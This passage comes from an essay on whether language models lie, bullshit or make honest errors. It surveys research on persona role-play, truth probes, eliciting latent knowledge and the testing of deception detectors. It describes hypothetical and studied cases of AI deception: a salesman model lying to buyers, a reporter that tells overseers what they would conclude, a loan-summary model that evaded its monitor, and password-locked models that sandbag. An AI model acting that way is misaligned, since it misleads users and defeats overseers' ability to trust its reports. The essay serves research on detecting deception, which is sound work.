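The verdict on "the sun circles the earth" also depends on whether anyone put it forward as true. The user asked for the game, but if the owner of a homework site gives the model the same instruction and hides it from visitors, a pupil who wants to know about the solar system will take the answer at face value.

| Who is speaking | What the speaker believes | Verdict if the user asked for the game | Verdict if the pupil asks |
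|---|---|---|---|
| The network | The earth circles the sun | Fiction | Lie |
| The conversation, with its usual beliefs | The earth circles the sun | Fiction | Lie |
| The conversation, if the instruction changed its beliefs | The sun circles the earth | Honest error | Honest error |
| The astronomer | The sun circles the earth | Honest error within the story | Honest error |
| Nothing that has beliefs | Nothing | Fiction | Bullshit, if it counts as a statement at all |

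The lies told to the pupil may also be bullshit. Unlike a model that has to avoid naming Australia's real capital, one that speaks as a medieval astronomer only has to represent what medieval astronomers thought. It could write its answer without using its knowledge of modern astronomy, and the answer would be the same if Copernicus had been wrong.

*Fictionalism about Personas* (2026) defends the view that the default assistant is a fictional character generated by the model. Presumably even "the earth circles the sun" is then a line in a story, and the assistant lies only in the sense that Iago lies in *Othello*. The pupil would then have no one to complain about, except possibly the owner of the site.

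### Which speakers each theory of belief allows

Interpretationists can choose whichever speaker makes the behaviour easiest to predict. The whole network is a poor choice, because it affirms or denies that the sun circles the earth depending on the prompt. Goldstein and Lederman predict a conversation's behaviour by supposing that it wants to be helpful, honest and harmless and also has whatever goals the prompt gives it. Playing an astronomer is one of those goals, so the conversation can still believe that the earth circles the sun. Beckmann and Butlin reply that this works badly when a conversation drifts into a new persona without being told to, and that attributing beliefs to personas would predict such cases better. A conversation may also be too large a unit because its branches can form different beliefs, as Smolin and Wilder found.

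Congdon objects that a single prompt to play a villain inverts a model's quasi-beliefs, so they look more like predictions about a context than like a psychological state. But actors also reverse what they say when the director tells them to, without changing what they believe. As with the salesman and the warehouse form, a task outside the role, such as planning a real spacecraft's route to Mars, would be a better test of whether the model's beliefs had changed.

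For a dispositionalist, the belief belongs to whatever has tendencies that form a stable pattern. The network can qualify if an instruction to play a part counts as an excuse for departing from the pattern, as politeness does for someone who hides her opinion of a friend's dungarees. The conversation qualifies more easily, because its tendencies need to be stable only while it lasts. The astronomer character qualifies only if he stays consistent about astronomy when someone argues with him or gives him a practical task.

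On a representationalist account, the network could store the belief in its weights and retrieve it in its activations during a conversation. The astronomer has a belief of his own only if the network represents "the sun circles the earth" as true while he speaks. If the network represents only that he believes this, it describes the belief without holding it, as a biographer can describe Ptolemy's astronomy without accepting it.

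Berger and Dung propose testing whether the network's internal marker of truth changes with the character. If every internal state that might count as a belief changed, that would support the view that only characters have beliefs. If some stayed the same, that would count against the view that everything a model does is role-play. Lampinen and colleagues found that a direction in activation space that distinguishes true from false claims changed with the character. Berger and Dung cite this result, as do Beckmann and Butlin. Two later experiments suggest that the answer depends on how the model came to play the character and on what the probe measures.

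### What changes inside a model that plays Darwin

In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, the researchers had Llama 3.3 70B play 15 historical personas. Ten were real people, such as Darwin, and five were general types from a period. For each persona they wrote 120 false statements that the person would probably have believed, such as "The luminiferous aether transmits light waves", and 120 that the person would have rejected, on matching topics. Since all the statements are false today, comparing the two sets shows whether the character makes a difference.

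They induced the personas in several ways. The lightest was an instruction describing the character. Another was a list of up to 32 questions with first-person biographical answers. They also trained the model on 300 answers in character and tried Open Character Training, which trains a model on a written description of a character's outlook and then on the character's reflections about itself. For comparison, they trained other copies on bad medical advice. Such training is known to cause emergent misalignment, in which training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model behave badly in many unrelated ways.

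A probe then scored each statement on a scale where 0 was the model's average for false statements and 1 its average for true ones. The researchers also wrote a false claim into the model's reply, challenged it with "Are you sure? Many experts disagree", and recorded whether the model stood by the claim. In a separate test, they asked a question whose answer depended on the claim.

| Training of Llama 3.3 70B | Rise in probe score | Stood by the claim | Reasoned from the claim |
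|---|---|---|---|
| 300 answers in character | 0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Open Character Training | 0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Emergent misalignment | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

The rise for emergent misalignment isn't strictly comparable with the others because it comes from the statements that moved most. Those statements denied historical atrocities or endorsed the people who committed them.

When only instructed to play the character, the model gave the character's name, birthplace and occupation in every test, but its internal scores for the character's false beliefs stayed close to those for the matching falsehoods. The model trained on 300 answers often withdrew a claim while staying in character. This resembles an actor more than a believer. By contrast, after Open Character Training the model denied modern truths 37.5 percentage points more often, and the probe gave lower truth scores to facts that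 the character's era rejected. An astronomer created by this training would have a better claim to his own beliefs than one created by a sentence in a prompt.

The researchers doubt that the probe measures belief alone. It may respond to how coherent or likely a statement is, and they trained it on plain facts, whereas the aether is a falsehood that physicists once believed. The scores did help to predict which statements the model would defend, though the correlation was only 0.21. The model defended about 7% of statements that scored one standard deviation below the average and 27% of those that scored one above. Emergent misalignment also changed the direction in activation space that best separated true from false, so the researchers had to train a new probe on each altered model, and the old and new probes may not measure the same thing.

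Another reason for caution is that the statements appeared in the user's turn. In a small experiment on another model, Beckmann and Butlin found that persona-related activity during the user's turns hardly depended on which persona was answering. The probe might therefore have shown how the model reads somebody else's remark about the aether, not how it represents its own. This is less likely because the probe's results didn't change significantly when the researchers moved the statements to the model's turn.

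### Whether probes recover the assistant's view

In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) had models produce the false statements themselves. They wrote prompts for 15 characters, including a "dogmatic Ptolemaic astronomer", a flat-earther and a Party member from *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, and about 100 yes-or-no questions for each. Three models answered every question both as the character and as a helpful assistant, which produced 8,916 responses.

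They define a model's default belief as what the helpful assistant consistently says when it has no incentive to lie. To establish it, they asked each question five times under the assistant prompt and discarded questions on which the assistant got the facts wrong. They count any response that contradicts the default belief as a lie, so by this definition the astronomer lies when he says the sun circles the earth.

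They then tested whether eight probes from earlier work could separate the two kinds of response. They scored each probe by how often it ranked a true answer above a false one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On Llama 3.3 70B, most probes scored between 0.86 and 0.94. But every false answer came with a character prompt and every true one with the assistant prompt, so a probe could score well by recognising the prompt. When they placed both answers after the character prompt, several probes scored much lower, and one fell from 0.90 to 0.33.

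Further tests suggest that these probes were responding partly to whether the model obeyed its prompt. A model told to play an astronomer who says that the sun circles the earth is obeying when it says so, so the probes may not have been following the astronomer's beliefs instead of the assistant's. In one test, the prompt described a character who privately believed something false, such as that 7 × 6 = 13, but didn't tell the model to express it. Several of the probes still picked out the truth perfectly. In another, the model had to put the answer to 7 + 6 in square brackets, and the researchers compared "(13)", which is correct but in the wrong brackets, with "[11]". Nearly all the probes ranked "[11]" higher. Obedience could also explain findings that a model's representation of truth changes with its persona.

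Von Klinski and colleagues trained a new probe that included cases in which the instructions required a false answer. The probe scored 0.98 whether or not the two answers shared a prompt. So while Llama processes the astronomer's words, its activations still contain enough information to tell that they are false. This fits the finding that prompted characters leave a model's representation of truth largely unchanged. However, the researchers kept only questions on which the assistant was right, so the test can't show whether the probe detects what the assistant believes or what is true. Telling these apart would require questions on which the assistant is consistently wrong.

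### Whether the default assistant is the right speaker

The definition of default belief meets the independence requirement, because the assistant's neutral answers are separate from the astronomer's, but it doesn't by itself meet the bearer requirement. Von Klinski and colleagues chose the assistant as the standard for safety, since a falsehood can do the same harm to a reader whatever caused it. That is a good reason to detect the astronomer's falsehoods, but it doesn't show that the assistant is speaking. By their definition, a model that writes a play about Ptolemy at a user's request lies whenever the character states his astronomy.

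A better argument for choosing the assistant is that a prompted character may be a part the assistant plays, which would make the assistant's belief the actor's own. The experiments on prompted characters give this some support. But in that case what the model says in the game is fiction, because actors don't lie by speaking their lines. To lie, the model would have to present the answer as true to a listener like the pupil.

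The argument also fails when training has replaced the assistant rather than given it a role to play. Suppose a company trains a model until it defends the view that the earth is the centre of the universe when challenged, relies on that view in planning and represents it as true. Judging the model's statements by what the original assistant would have said is like accusing a convert of lying because he used to believe otherwise. One could redefine the default as whatever the altered model says when nothing is at stake, but the speaker would then no longer be the familiar assistant.

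The shop's salesman is more like the homework site than the play, because the buyer never agreed to a performance and wants to know whether the phone has 5G. If the salesman is only a role, and the conversation still represents the phone as lacking 5G, then the belief and the "yes" belong to the same speaker and the "yes" is a lie. If the shop has trained a salesman who believes in every product he sells, the "yes" may be an honest error, even if the shop was dishonest in creating him.

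## What truth probes and latent knowledge show

Whether the salesman's "yes" is a lie depends partly on whether the model represents the phone as lacking 5G while answering. Researchers train truth probes to detect such representations. A probe result of "no 5G" during the sale shows that the truth can be decoded from the model's activations. It doesn't show that the model uses that information, let alone that it used it for this answer, so the result alone can't establish whether the "yes" is a lie.

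| Finding | Evidence that would support it in the shop |
|---|---|
| The truth can be decoded | A probe separates phones with 5G from phones without it, using only the assistant's activations |
| The model uses it | When researchers change what the probe reads, the assistant's answers and advice about phones change |
| The model used it for this answer | When they change it during this sale, the "yes" becomes less likely or the talk around it changes |

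Most work on probes concerns decoding.

### How to train a truth probe

Training a probe usually takes four steps:

1. Collect statements that people can confidently label, about half of them true ("The city of Paris is in France") and half false.
2. Run each statement through the language model and record the activations at one layer, usually at the last token. Information only flows forward through the text, so activations at earlier tokens can't reflect the whole statement.
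3. Train a classifier to predict the labels from the activations alone. It never sees the statement.
4. Test it on new statements, preferably about a different subject.

Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, use the most common kind of classifier, which is linear:

p = σ(w · (h − μ))

Here h is the list of activations for a statement, μ is their average over the training statements, and w is a list of weights, one for each activation. The function σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. Training adjusts the weights until p is close to 1 for true statements and close to 0 for false ones.

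Suppose a network had only two activations per layer, and training the probe gave them weights of 2 and −1. If the activations for "this phone has 5G" are 0.5 and 1.5 above average, the weighted sum is 2 × 0.5 − 1.5 = −0.5. Then p is about 0.38, so the probe classifies the statement as false. Llama 3.1 8B, the main model that Poulis and colleagues studied, has 4,096 activations per layer at each token. The weights define a direction in the space of possible activations, which researchers call a truth direction.

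The probability p is the probe's estimate and may not be the model's. Levinstein and Herrmann compare a probe to someone who forecasts share prices by asking her uncle, who is always wrong, and reversing his answer. Her forecasts are very good and all her information comes from him, but the forecasts aren't his beliefs, since he would buy the shares she expects to fall. A probe could similarly extract the truth from a network that doesn't use it.

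### Sentences with "not" in them

In 2023 Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell published one of the early truth probes in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*. They collected 6,084 statements about animals, cities, companies, chemical elements, inventions and scientific facts. They trained a small neural network on the activations of one of Meta's models as it processed statements about five of these subjects, then tested the network on the sixth. Their probes did well on the new subject, which suggested that the model represented truth similarly across all six.

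Levinstein and Herrmann repeated the experiment with LLaMA 30B, another Meta model. Their probes classified 81% to 83% of the scientific facts correctly, depending on the layer. They then negated some of the statements, turning "The earth orbits the sun" into "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", and accuracy fell to between 37% and 41%, worse than chance. They also trained new probes on the original versions of the test sentences and on 550 negated statements about companies. These probes still reached only 53% to 60% accuracy.

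A probe that ignored the word "not" would classify a sentence and its negation the same way. Its accuracy on the negations would then equal its error rate on the originals, about 18%. So the probes weren't simply ignoring the word, but they hadn't detected truth either.

Levinstein and Herrmann think the training data makes this hard to avoid. People can label only statements whose truth is clear to them, which rules out "France is hexagonal" or "We are morally responsible for our choices". On the statements that remain, a probe can score well by detecting something that merely correlates with truth.

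None of the three theories implies that LLaMA had no beliefs about the earth's orbit. A representationalist can say that the probe missed the relevant representation. Dispositionalists and interpretationists would look at how the model itself responds to "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", because a probe's output is not part of the model's behaviour. They would have reason to doubt that the model had a belief about the orbit only if it accepted both the sentence and its negation.

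### Looking for truth without labels

A probe trained on people's labels may learn what people think is true. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to avoid this by using no labels. They relied instead on logical consistency, since "yes" and "no" can't both be correct answers to the same question.

In their method, contrast-consistent search, they write out each question once with the answer "Yes" (x+) and once with "No" (x−), and record the activations for both. They subtract the average activations of all the "Yes" versions from each "Yes" version, and do the same for "No", so that the probe can't simply detect the last word. They then train the probe to make this loss as small as possible:

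(p(x+) − (1 − p(x−)))² + min(p(x+), p(x−))²

The formula doesn't include the correct answer. Its first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. The second is small only when at least one probability is close to 0, which stops the probe from outputting 0.5 for everything. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 give a loss of 0.01, two probabilities of 0.5 give 0.25, and two of 0.9 give 1.45.

Across five models and ten sets of questions, the probe averaged 71.2% accuracy, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers, after a correction for models that favoured one answer, and 83.7% for a probe trained with labels. Burns and colleagues also put wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt. This didn't affect most of the models, but UnifiedQA's accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the probe's accuracy on the same model went from 82.1% to 83.8%. The truth could therefore still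 be decoded when the answers got worse, which is what one would expect if the model were lying, but also if it were imitating the errors in its prompt without using the information it had stored.

Levinstein and Herrmann tried the method on LLaMA 30B with simple sentences and their negations. Accuracy was between 50% and 57%. The lowest possible score is 50%, because the method doesn't identify which of its two groups is the true one, and researchers use whichever labelling gives the higher accuracy. The loss was still very low. At the last layer, the probe gave an average of 0.968 to sentences without a negation and 0.035 to sentences with one, so it had mostly learned to detect "not".

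They argue that no requirement of logical consistency could single out truth, because for any property, including being "true and widely believed", the probability that a sentence has it and the probability that it doesn't add up to 1. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) turned this argument into a proof in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*. For any property that a question either has (h = 1) or lacks (h = 0), such as containing an odd number of letters, a probe that outputs p(x+) = h and p(x−) = 1 − h has a loss of (h − h)² + min(h, 1 − h)² = 0, the best possible score.

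The proof shows only that such probes exist, so Farquhar and colleagues ran experiments to see whether training finds them. They asked Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind model, whether film reviews were positive, and added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt. The probes' accuracy on the reviews fell to chance, while many of the probes identified the added word perfectly. In another version, the prompt included the opinion of a character called Alice, and the probes predicted her opinion instead of the tone of the review. In a third, the prompt described only Alice's general attitude, and almost half of the probes still predicted her opinion when the text was about a company.

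The experiments with Alice matter most for the shop example because they concern the bearer requirement. A probe trained in this way on the assistant's conversations might detect what the salesman character or the buyer thinks. Many sets of beliefs are logically consistent, so interpretationists face a similar difficulty, but they also require the beliefs to explain what the model does. The loss function doesn't include this requirement, but a representationalist can add it by checking whether the model uses what the probe found.

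### How far truth directions generalise

Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark gave more encouraging evidence in *The Geometry of Truth* (2023). As Poulis and colleagues describe it, they first located activations that influenced a model's output, then looked for a representation of truth in them. A linear probe could separate true statements from false ones, and it also worked on other topics and sentence structures. Since they chose the activations for their influence, this is some evidence that the model uses the information the probe decodes.

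Later work has found that the direction depends on the layer. Poulis and colleagues trained a probe at every layer of Llama 3.1 8B on sentences such as "The city of Paris is in France". From layer 4 onwards, the probes were nearly perfect on new sentences of this kind. But between layers 4 and 10 they got almost every negated sentence backwards, a problem that disappeared in the middle layers. The early layers seem to mix truth with whether the sentence contains "not", and later layers separate the two.

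This can't fully explain the failures that Levinstein and Herrmann found, since they used the last few of LLaMA's 60 layers. They also used a different model and a more complicated probe, and nobody has established which difference matters.

Probes also have trouble when the model has to work something out. Poulis and colleagues tested statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by five cities. The probe trained on single facts failed on these, even though they required the same kind of knowledge, and performance began to drop at lists of three. Probing worked for arithmetic with one operation but not with two or three. In the shop, a probe might therefore work for "this phone has 5G" and fail for "exactly two of these phones have 5G". The wording of the prompt matters too. For simple facts, adding "Is the following correct?" before the statement made the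 truth direction almost perpendicular to the original one.

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) proposes an idea that could reconcile the successes and failures of truth probes: a network contains some truth directions that work almost everywhere and others that work for only one subject. In Llama 3.3 70B, probes trained on any one of five kinds of truth (definitional, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical) mostly worked on the others, but they scored only about 0.55 on sycophantic answers, where 0.5 is chance. A probe trained on all the data together did well on everything, so a general direction did exist.

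Ying and colleagues collected the sycophantic answers by asking science questions, then repeating them with a message from a user who claimed expertise, such as a PhD in mathematics, and favoured another answer. They counted a switch to the user's answer as a lie. But deferring to an expert can be reasonable. If the model had changed its mind, its answer was an honest error and the probes were right not to flag it. The probe trained on sycophantic answers could separate the two groups, but it may have been detecting deference rather than lying.

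Ying and colleagues also tested whether the model uses these directions. In the smaller Llama 3.1 8B, they shifted the activations and measured the odds of a correct answer relative to a wrong one of the same type. Shifting along directions specific to one subject raised these odds by about 5% on average, while shifting along the general direction lowered them by about 7%. So the direction that best decodes truth across subjects may not be one the model uses. They suggest that a probe might combine several specific directions into a general one that the model doesn't use in its own processing.

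Probes are also harder to use in a long sales conversation. Ichmoukhamedov and Martens (2025), in *Exploring the generalization of LLM truth directions on conversational formats*, found that probes trained on single statements worked on short conversations that ended with a falsehood. The probes worked very poorly when small talk followed the falsehood, but improved when the researchers added a closing request to look for lies. The researchers wrote the conversations in advance, so the results concern falsehoods in a text rather than lies by the model. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) reports that probes generalise well but casts doubt on whether every model has a truth direction.

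For a representationalist, these results are better evidence for a patchwork of representations than for a single marker of truth. A dispositionalist might compare the model to a person who reasons well about money and badly about medicine, and would expect some of its beliefs to be firmer than others. An interpretationist can attribute beliefs to the model without finding a common direction, as long as its answers about cities, sums and phones make sense together.

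### A reporter that tells people what they would conclude

Probes may be most useful where people can't check a model's answers, but there the choice of training data becomes a serious problem. Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu described this problem in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2021). In their example, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault. It predicts what the vault's cameras will show, and to do this well it has to represent what is happening in the vault. The owners also train a reporter, a component that answers questions using those representations, and reward it for answers they judge to be correct.

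One reporter might find where the network represents the diamond and translate that into words. Another might work out what a person watching the cameras would conclude and say that. The translator and the imitator give the same answer and get the same reward whenever the owners judge correctly, but the imitator gets more reward whenever they judge wrongly. If a thief takes the diamond and leaves a picture of it in front of the camera, the translator answers that the diamond is gone, and the imitator answers that it is safe.

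The imitator would give that answer whether or not the diamond was there, as long as the cameras showed one. This is close to what Frankfurt means by bullshit. The imitator responds only to evidence that determines what its audience will accept. Even if it is sincerely answering a different question, about what the owners would think, it presents its answer as the answer to the question they asked.

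Whether it is also lying depends on how it works and who the speaker is. If the whole system is one speaker, it has the information that the diamond is gone but doesn't use it, so its answer is both a lie and bullshit, as with the shop assistant. If the reporter is a separate speaker that never uses information about the diamond's position, it has no belief about the diamond and is only bullshitting. An imitator could also start from what really happened and remove whatever the cameras missed. The belief that the diamond is gone would then help produce the statement that it is safe, which looks much more like a lie.

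A representationalist can in principle tell these designs apart by tracing the steps that lead to the answer. An interpretationist can't if both kinds of imitator answer every possible question the same way. For a dispositionalist, the imitator always has the incentive to please, so its answers can't show what it believes about the diamond.

### Right answers that models don't give

Models also give wrong answers when they seem to have the right one and have no apparent reason to withhold it. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) measured this in three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They used about 1,700 questions, such as who wrote a certain book, and sampled 1,000 answers to each. They paired every correct answer with every incorrect one and defined the model's knowledge as the share of pairs in which the correct answer scores higher. The score can be external,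 based on the probabilities the model gives to words, or internal, based on a probe.

In one example, Gemma 2 9B had to name the company that produces the Volvo B58, a bus. BMW makes an engine that is also called the B58. The candidate answers included two correct ones, "Volvo" and "Volvo Buses", and four incorrect ones, which makes eight pairs of a correct and an incorrect answer. The model's probability of writing each answer was higher for the correct answer in only 3 of the 8 pairs. It gave "BMW" a probability of 0.761 and "Volvo" 0.012. Asking the model whether each answer was true ranked 5 pairs correctly, and the probe ranked all 8 correctly.

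Internal knowledge exceeded external knowledge by 40% on average, by 57% for Gemma and by 14% for Llama. In 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every incorrect one, even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts. Gekhman and colleagues describe this as perfect knowledge that the model fails to express.

That description is generous, because in the Volvo example the probe ranked the better answers higher but gave "Volvo Buses" only 0.465 and "Volvo" 0.080, so both correct answers would have fallen below the usual threshold of 0.5. The experiment shows that the truth can be decoded, but since the model never gives the correct answer, there is little evidence that it uses the truth. Dispositionalists would say that such a model fails a basic condition for belief, since it doesn't say "Volvo Buses" when asked, although it may be an in-between case if it recognises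 the answer. An interpretationist would predict Gemma's answers better by supposing that it confuses the bus with the engine.

Simhi, Herzig and colleagues (2024), in *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations*, judged what a model knew by its behaviour, counting it as knowing an answer if it gave that answer in all six attempts. They then changed the prompt slightly and asked again. Llama 3.1 8B had named the polar bear as the national animal of Greenland, but when told to be entirely factual and precise, it named the Arctic fox. With instructions of this kind, the three models they tested gave wrong answers to between 4% and 12% of the questions whose answers they knew. When the prompt contained a few false answers to other questions, the figure was as high as 24%.

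These errors differed from errors due to ignorance. Adding an instruction to be factual despite any problems in the text corrected 9% to 51% of the errors about known facts, but at most about 3% of the errors due to ignorance.

Larger models have the same problem. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as encoded if the model could supply it in its original context, for instance by completing the passage. They counted it as known only if the model could also answer four questions about it, two in each direction, such as where Oasis played their first gig and which band first played at the Boardwalk club. The leading models of 2025, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, had encoded 95% to 98% of the facts but didn't know 25% to 33% of them without reasoning first. Reasoning recovered 40% to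 65% of the facts that models had encoded but couldn't recall directly.

The definitions account for some of this gap, because a model counts as encoding a fact after one success but doesn't count as knowing it if it fails a single question. But the models recognised the answers to reversed questions in multiple-choice tests as easily as those to direct questions, so they seem to have trouble retrieving the answers. This fits Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's distinction between storing a belief and accessing it. Schwitzgebel could describe the same models as having in-between beliefs, and the experiment did not examine the models' internals.

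### Why the right answer loses

Several studies trace the failure to the start of the answer. In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) gave 16 models only the first token of the correct answer and let them continue. This corrected between a fifth and a half of the errors on answers longer than one token, while a random first token made performance worse. The corrections might only reflect better guessing, because the first token contains information about the answer. But models also continued a correct start more confidently than an incorrect start of the same type that they had considered equally likely, which suggests that they partly recognised the correct one.

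*Beyond Reasoning* (2026) describes correct answers that are among a model's least likely outputs. Using reinforcement learning to reward the model's own rare correct answers made it produce them reliably without teaching it new facts.

Ruscio and Thompson (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, which has the same main title as Sok's paper, took questions on which a model chose the wrong first word and checked whether they could decode the right one from the network's earlier layers. They counted it as decodable if it scored higher in the middle layers than the first words of up to eight other answers of the same kind, even if some unrelated word scored higher. When they scored words as if the network had stopped at those layers, the right word passed this test in 23% to 42% of cases. Two other methods gave similar rates but often succeeded on different questions, and all three decoded the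 right word in only 10% to 16% of the failures. Ruscio and Thompson therefore warn against treating what they decoded as a belief.

They also tested whether the representation of the right answer affected the model's output. When they removed that answer's direction from the activations, the answer fell further behind the wrong one, while removing a random direction made almost no difference. They note that the selection of cases for this test still needs checking. If the result holds, the representation of the truth could be decoded and also influenced the output when the model answered wrongly, making the right answer more likely but not likely enough to be chosen.

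### Neither lies, bullshit nor honest errors

The model that answered "Arctic fox" said something false while it had "polar bear" available, which makes the answer a lie under the loosest reading of the belief condition. But a model can store the right answer without representing "Arctic fox" as false when it speaks, and nothing suggests that this model chose the Arctic fox because it wasn't the polar bear. Its answer resembles that of the driver who forgot that the bridge was closed.

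It isn't plainly bullshit either, because the model's answers are at least partly sensitive to the truth. The model answered the question with an Arctic animal, it usually gets such questions right by the same means, and instructions to be factual sometimes help. But influences unrelated to the truth can also affect the choice. Ruscio and Thompson found that in most failures, the model's general preference among words, which is linked to how common they are, already favoured the wrong answer. Removing this preference rarely restored the right answer, so it is only part of the cause.

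An honest error would require the model to believe that the national animal is the Arctic fox. The model had answered "polar bear" six times out of six, and it would be strange for a new belief to appear after a small change of wording, with no new evidence. A representationalist could still call the answer an honest error if the network had briefly represented the Arctic fox as the national animal and used that representation. For a dispositionalist, one deviant answer hardly changes the pattern, so the model still believes that the national animal is the polar bear. An interpretationist would largely agree and treat the answer as noise, like the stray dots in Dennett's picture.

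Parents make errors like this when they call one child by another's name. They aren't lying, they don't believe the name is right, and they may care a good deal about getting it right. We call this a slip, and the classification of the shop assistant's answers should include slips.

Other wrong answers fit the original verdicts better. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, blocked the flow of information from the name in a question to the place where the model writes its answer. This made a large difference for some false answers, such as "Barack Obama was born in the city of Chicago", because the model had relied on a learned association between Obama and Chicago. It made little difference for others, such as a birthplace for the obscure Brenda Johnston. In a Llama model, probes and other detectors scored 0.86 to 0.93 at identifying errors of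 the Johnston kind, but only 0.48 to 0.69 on errors of the Obama kind.

Cheang and colleagues conclude that a model's internal states mainly reflect whether it is recalling something, not whether what it recalls is true. If the model names a birthplace that doesn't depend on who the person is, its answer is a good candidate for bullshit. The answer about Obama looks more like an honest error, since the model produced it the same way it produces true answers. But the researchers didn't check whether the model could also name Honolulu. If it could, the Obama answer may have been another slip.

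A slip and a lie can look the same to a probe, because the truth is decodable in both. They should differ in how the truth affects the assistant's behavior. In a slip, it makes the right answer more likely, but something else influences the answer more strongly. In a lie, it also guides the deception, for example by affecting which specification sheet the assistant hides from the buyer. If researchers removed "no 5G" from the assistant's activations and the only effect was to make "yes" more likely, the original answer could have been a slip or a lie. If the assistant also stopped hiding the sheet, they would have evidence of a lie.

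## Testing lie detectors on models whose beliefs are known

To show that a detector catches lies, researchers need statements they already know are lies. They have to know that the model believed the opposite of what it said, since a false statement may be an honest error, and they have to learn this without using the detector. But any method that reveals such a belief is itself a lie detector, so researchers can test a new detector only on lies that another method has already identified.

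Doctors have a similar problem when they can check a new test only on patients diagnosed using an older one. If the older test misses mild cases, they can't learn how well the new one detects them. Likewise, existing methods would be most likely to miss lies from a capable model that hides its beliefs well.

The circularity may be avoidable, because the older method can use evidence that isn't given to the new one. An experimenter might work out what the shop assistant believes from the warehouse form it fills in, then give the detector only the sales talk. This works if the assistant has the same belief when it fills in the form as when it talks to the customer.

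### How honest answers end up labelled as lies

*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, by Lewis Smith, Bilal Chughtai and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, argues that researchers don't yet have the examples they need. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda are interested in strategic deception, in which a system systematically tries to give someone a false belief to achieve something. They take an interpretationist view of belief.

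Behaviour that looks strategic may be a learned reflex. A dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet, then plays in the garden, may want its owner to believe it needs the toilet, or it may have learned that whining gets the door opened. Smith and colleagues raise the same question about a model that summarises loan applications. Its training rewarded it for favouring certain nationalities but penalised it for mentioning nationality. It learned to describe the disfavoured applicants in more critical language, which the monitor did not catch. It may have planned this, or it may only have picked up a habit of harsher wording. They think a habit is more likely, because the training was so narrow, but someone would have to investigate to find out.

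Role-play causes a different kind of mislabelling. One prompt from the MASK benchmark casts the model as a secret service agent guarding classified documents under the White House. The President asks whether everything is secure after an incident that only the agent knows about. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote that it snapped to attention, described its own unflinching face and assured him that all the documents were safe. MASK would count this as dishonest, but liars don't describe their own posture, so Gemini was probably writing fiction. When Smith and colleagues asked Gemini who would send such prompts, it often guessed an AI safety researcher. The question itself may have suggested this answer, so it is weaker evidence of what Gemini assumed while answering the President.

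A prompt can also change what a model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a rival model, and it then claimed to be Qwen. If a researcher had first asked Gemini in a neutral setting which model it was, they would count this claim as a lie. But Gemini gave up the claim only when shown convincing evidence or given prompts close to jailbreaks. Telling it to *pretend* to be Qwen didn't have the same effect, so it probably wasn't just obeying. Smith and colleagues think Gemini had come to believe it was Qwen, which would make its answers honest errors. A representationalist would also want to know whether anything inside the network had changed from "I am Gemini" to "I am Qwen".

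We can be fairly sure that a dog wants food, so we can infer from its movements where it thinks the food is. With a language model, we are unsure of both its beliefs and its desires. It is also hard to catch a chatbot lying when all it does is write.

Smith and colleagues consider five ways round these difficulties and think that each is useful but insufficient:

- Researchers could look for statements that the model believes to be false and ignore whether it means to deceive. Such statements are easier to produce, but reflexes, role-play and changed beliefs cause the same trouble.
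- They could rely on the chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes before its answer. If the model writes there that it will deceive someone, the label is fairly safe. But a detector that works on such examples may recognise only deception that the model has put into words.
- They could train a belief into a model. They would then have to check that the training had worked, using the same methods as for any other belief.
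- They could study agents at work, whose actions may contradict their words. But behaviour outside the laboratory has more possible explanations.
- They could train detectors on simple lies and hope that these also catch strategic ones. To find out whether they do, researchers would need examples of strategic deception.

### Models that may only have learned a reflex

In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) combined several of these approaches. They began with doubts about existing model organisms, which are models that researchers train to show a behaviour such as lying. A model trained to say that the sky is green may still believe that the sky is blue, in which case it is lying. It may have come to believe that the sky is green, which makes its answer an honest error. Or it may have learned to produce the sentence with no sense that it is false, which they compare to a sneeze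 in their summary on the forum LessWrong.

They surveyed seven families of model organisms that other researchers had released, and for most they found little evidence that the models held the beliefs they were supposed to be hiding. The creators of three families had checked only the models' behaviour. One group had trained models to do badly on tests unless the prompt contained a password, and wrote that the models "probably don't conceptualise themselves as sandbagging", or deliberately underperforming. Another group's model gives hints about a secret word that never appears in its training data. This is better evidence of a hidden belief, but the model might have learned which hints to give without representing the word.

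Many of these models are versions of Llama 3.3 70B, whose descriptions of itself are unreliable. Even the ordinary Llama, which has no hidden goal, confessed to things like concealed motives on 17% to 27% of questions in three sets. So a confession from a version with a real secret is weak evidence that it knows the secret.

Under the usual definition, if a model believes the sky is blue but reflexively says "green", its answer is both a lie and bullshit, like any false statement made with an idle belief. Cooney and colleagues use a narrower definition, which requires the model to know that it is lying in the context where it lies. This excludes the reflexive answer, and probably also slips such as calling the Arctic fox Greenland's national animal. The narrower definition suits their purpose, because a detector can't pick up a sign of lying that isn't there. But it also leads them to try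 to exclude much of what Frankfurt would call bullshit from their tests.

### Thirteen models with something to hide

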